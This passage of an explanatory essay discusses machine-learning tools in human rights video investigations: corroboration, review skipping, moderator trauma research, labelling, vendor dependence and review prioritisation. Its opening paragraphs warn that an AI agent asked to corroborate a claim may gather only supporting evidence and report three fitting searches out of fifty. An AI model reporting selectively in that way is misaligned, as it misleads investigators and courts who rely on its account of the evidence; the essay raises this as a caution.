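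Corroboration proposed by an agent needs particular care because an agent asked to support a claim will search for supporting evidence. For the misdated video in the third section, an agent told to corroborate an attack on 21 June might return news of fighting that week, a satellite image of the right street and a second upload of the same clip. All three could be accurate even though the date is wrong. The agent should therefore be told just as clearly to search for evidence against the claim, such as winter footage of the same street.

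The log should include every search the agent ran. An agent that tries 50 searches and reports only the three that fit can make a weak claim look well supported. If one model flags a video, writes its summary and assesses the corroboration, agreement between those outputs is not independent evidence.

Some software already skips human review for certain tasks. Uwazi's *How machine-learning (ML) extraction works* describes one feature that suggests values for a person to review and another that divides documents into paragraphs and files them directly, with "nothing to review". Skipping review is reasonable when dividing up a document, because mistakes are usually visible and easy to fix, but it would be reckless for a field that records who ordered a killing.

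### Distress in the review queue

Automation can greatly reduce viewing time while barely reducing the amount of graphic material people see. Suppose that only the 1,000 relevant videos in the invented archive show severe injuries, and that all of them do. Someone watching the whole archive would see one about every 33 hours. A reviewer of the detector's flags would see one every 24 minutes, or every seven minutes at the stricter threshold. The investigators who authenticate the videos would watch only these, and may replay the worst few seconds many times to identify a voice or a weapon.

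Social media companies already use software to remove most prohibited content, while human moderators judge roughly 700 to 2,000 harder cases a day, including torture, according to Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*.

Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 moderators, about 80% of those at one international company. Almost a quarter had moderate to severe psychological distress. Moderators who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. They also had more symptoms of secondary trauma, which comes from exposure to other people's suffering.

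However, the survey asked how often moderators saw content they found distressing. Moderators who were already struggling may have found more of it distressing, so the difference does not prove that daily exposure caused the symptoms. The moderators also worked in the entertainment industry, and most of what they saw was probably milder than war footage.

Other research suggests that the concentration of disturbing material matters. *What Comes First, Job Burnout or Secondary Traumatic Stress?* describes the frequency of indirect exposure to trauma as the most consistent predictor of secondary traumatic stress. *Impact of Traumatic Material on Professionals in Analytical and Secondary Investigative Roles* cites studies that link secondary traumatic stress to time spent with disturbing material rather than to a heavy workload. A manager who measures only total hours could therefore conclude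 that automation has made the job easier when the job has become worse.

Human rights workers had serious mental health problems before machine-learning tools became common. In *Mental Health Functioning in the Human Rights Field*, an online survey of 346 current and former human rights workers, 19.4% met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. Respondents chose whether to take part, and many do work other than viewing footage, so this figure can't be taken as the rate among video investigators.

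Software can blur images or remove their colour, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. Lewitzka and colleagues randomly assigned 309 people to judge normal, blurred or greyscale images in a simulated moderation task. The changes had no significant effect on mood, anxiety or unwanted memories of the images. People who saw blurred images reported working hard to imagine the missing details. In a second experiment, 365 people chose their own format, and anxiety and negative mood increased by similar amounts whether or not they chose altered images.

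Each experiment used 32 images in one short session, so the results cannot rule out a benefit over months of work. An earlier study found that greyscale images improved real moderators' positive mood, but the moderators knew about the change and may have expected it to help. Investigators often need to see the colour of a uniform or the detail of a wound, so they could use altered images only for the first look.

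Warnings may be more practical. Woodhams and Duran (2024), in *A model for secondary traumatic stress following workplace exposure to traumatic material*, build on a theory that people are more likely to make sense of an event if it is predictable, and less likely to be left with vivid, fragmentary memories that return involuntarily. They also cite research suggesting that added context can make such memories easier to trigger. If a team does use warnings, wording such as "severe injury, with screaming" would also protect the reviewer's independence, because it doesn't reveal whether the detector found a munition.

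The safest arrangement is probably to limit each person's hours with graphic material and mix in other work, such as checking satellite images or records. That spreads the exposure over more people, and a small team may not have enough.

### Labels, search skills and vendors

Labelling is easy to leave out of the workload because it often happens before anyone measures the savings. UPR Info supplied more than 60,000 hand-labelled examples for its classifier, according to HURIDOCS. Google also provided a $1 million grant and seven full-time fellows for six months, or about three and a half years of one person's work. The grant and fellows supported tools for several organisations, so only part of that support should be counted against UPR Info's savings. But a group that starts without labels or a grant should expect to save less in its first year.

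Labelling can also cause distress. A person who labels 5,000 videos at two minutes each spends about 167 hours on the task and, if half the videos show killings, sees one every four minutes on average. Outsourcing moves that exposure to people who may have less support and may not recognise a local uniform. It also gives more people access to confidential footage. A team that uses its own experts gets better labels, but those experts have less time for authentication.

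Verification continues after the first model is trained. Uwazi's *How to extract metadata from your documents* tells users to retrain the model after reviewing a batch of suggestions, so reviewers also contribute to its training.

Investigators may also lose the ability to search without software, a plausible risk that has not been measured. The researcher in the Ilovaisk trial already knew the subject from searching by hand, but someone who has only reviewed the software's flags may not learn which accounts post first, what people call a weapon, or what an ordinary day's footage looks like. A team could reserve a few hours a month for unaided searches and compare the results with the detector's, which might reveal gaps like the abandoned camera in Rio.

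Teams also come to depend on vendors. The Bangladesh project used Gemini and Google's location services for geolocation, and open-source models for tasks such as face matching. A company can raise its prices, withdraw a model or change how it treats violent footage, and the team may have to repeat its tests each time. Comparing the answers for 1,000 known videos with the footage by hand would take about 33 hours. Courts may also ask how the model reached a result, which Eron and colleagues consider an open problem for opaque commercial systems.

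HURIDOCS avoids part of this by publishing its extraction software and running the models on its own virtual machines. Smaller groups can use the software without sending documents to a large AI company. They still depend on HURIDOCS to maintain it, which has depended on grants from Google and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation.

### Deciding what to check first

If authenticating a file takes four hours, a team with 1,800 hours can authenticate only 450 of the 900 correctly flagged files in the hypothetical archive. The team should preserve all 900 before choosing which to authenticate, because saving a file takes far less time than authenticating it, and the online copy may disappear.

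Massacres have a strong claim to attention, but a team that puts the most severe cases first has to judge severity before it has verified anything, usually from what is visible. Videos of bodies would go ahead of videos of an empty food warehouse, even if a siege killed more people. Less violent abuses, such as repeated night raids, might wait for years, although the pattern could be important evidence of a policy.

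Reviewing by uncertainty means starting with the items the model classifies with the least confidence. Human labels on these items are especially useful for improving the detector, and this is how the Norwegian census project found so many wrong codes. But this order leaves the model's confident mistakes until last, and it can be a slow way to find evidence. In the invented archive, a reviewer who spends an hour on flags above the stricter threshold finds more than eight relevant videos. A reviewer who spends an hour on flags between the two thresholds finds one about a third of the time. The weaker flags may still matter if they include most of the night attacks.

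A team can also start with whatever a prosecutor, court or sanctions body can use now. The work is then more likely to have consequences, and the recipient can say which facts are in dispute. But this favours victims whose cases already have a forum. In Burkina Faso, according to Human Rights Watch, the authorities have not brought any member of the armed forces to justice for serious crimes. The country has also left the regional bloc whose court its citizens could use. A rule based on current cases would have given victims there little attention. It could also neglect evidence that helps the accused, unless the team sets aside time to look for it.

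No single order of review suits every investigation, but the team can get some idea of what its priority rule leaves unreviewed by spending 180 of its 1,800 hours on 45 videos chosen at random from all 900. It should also record why each remaining video is waiting, so that later readers of the database can distinguish videos nobody has had time to authenticate from those that failed authentication.
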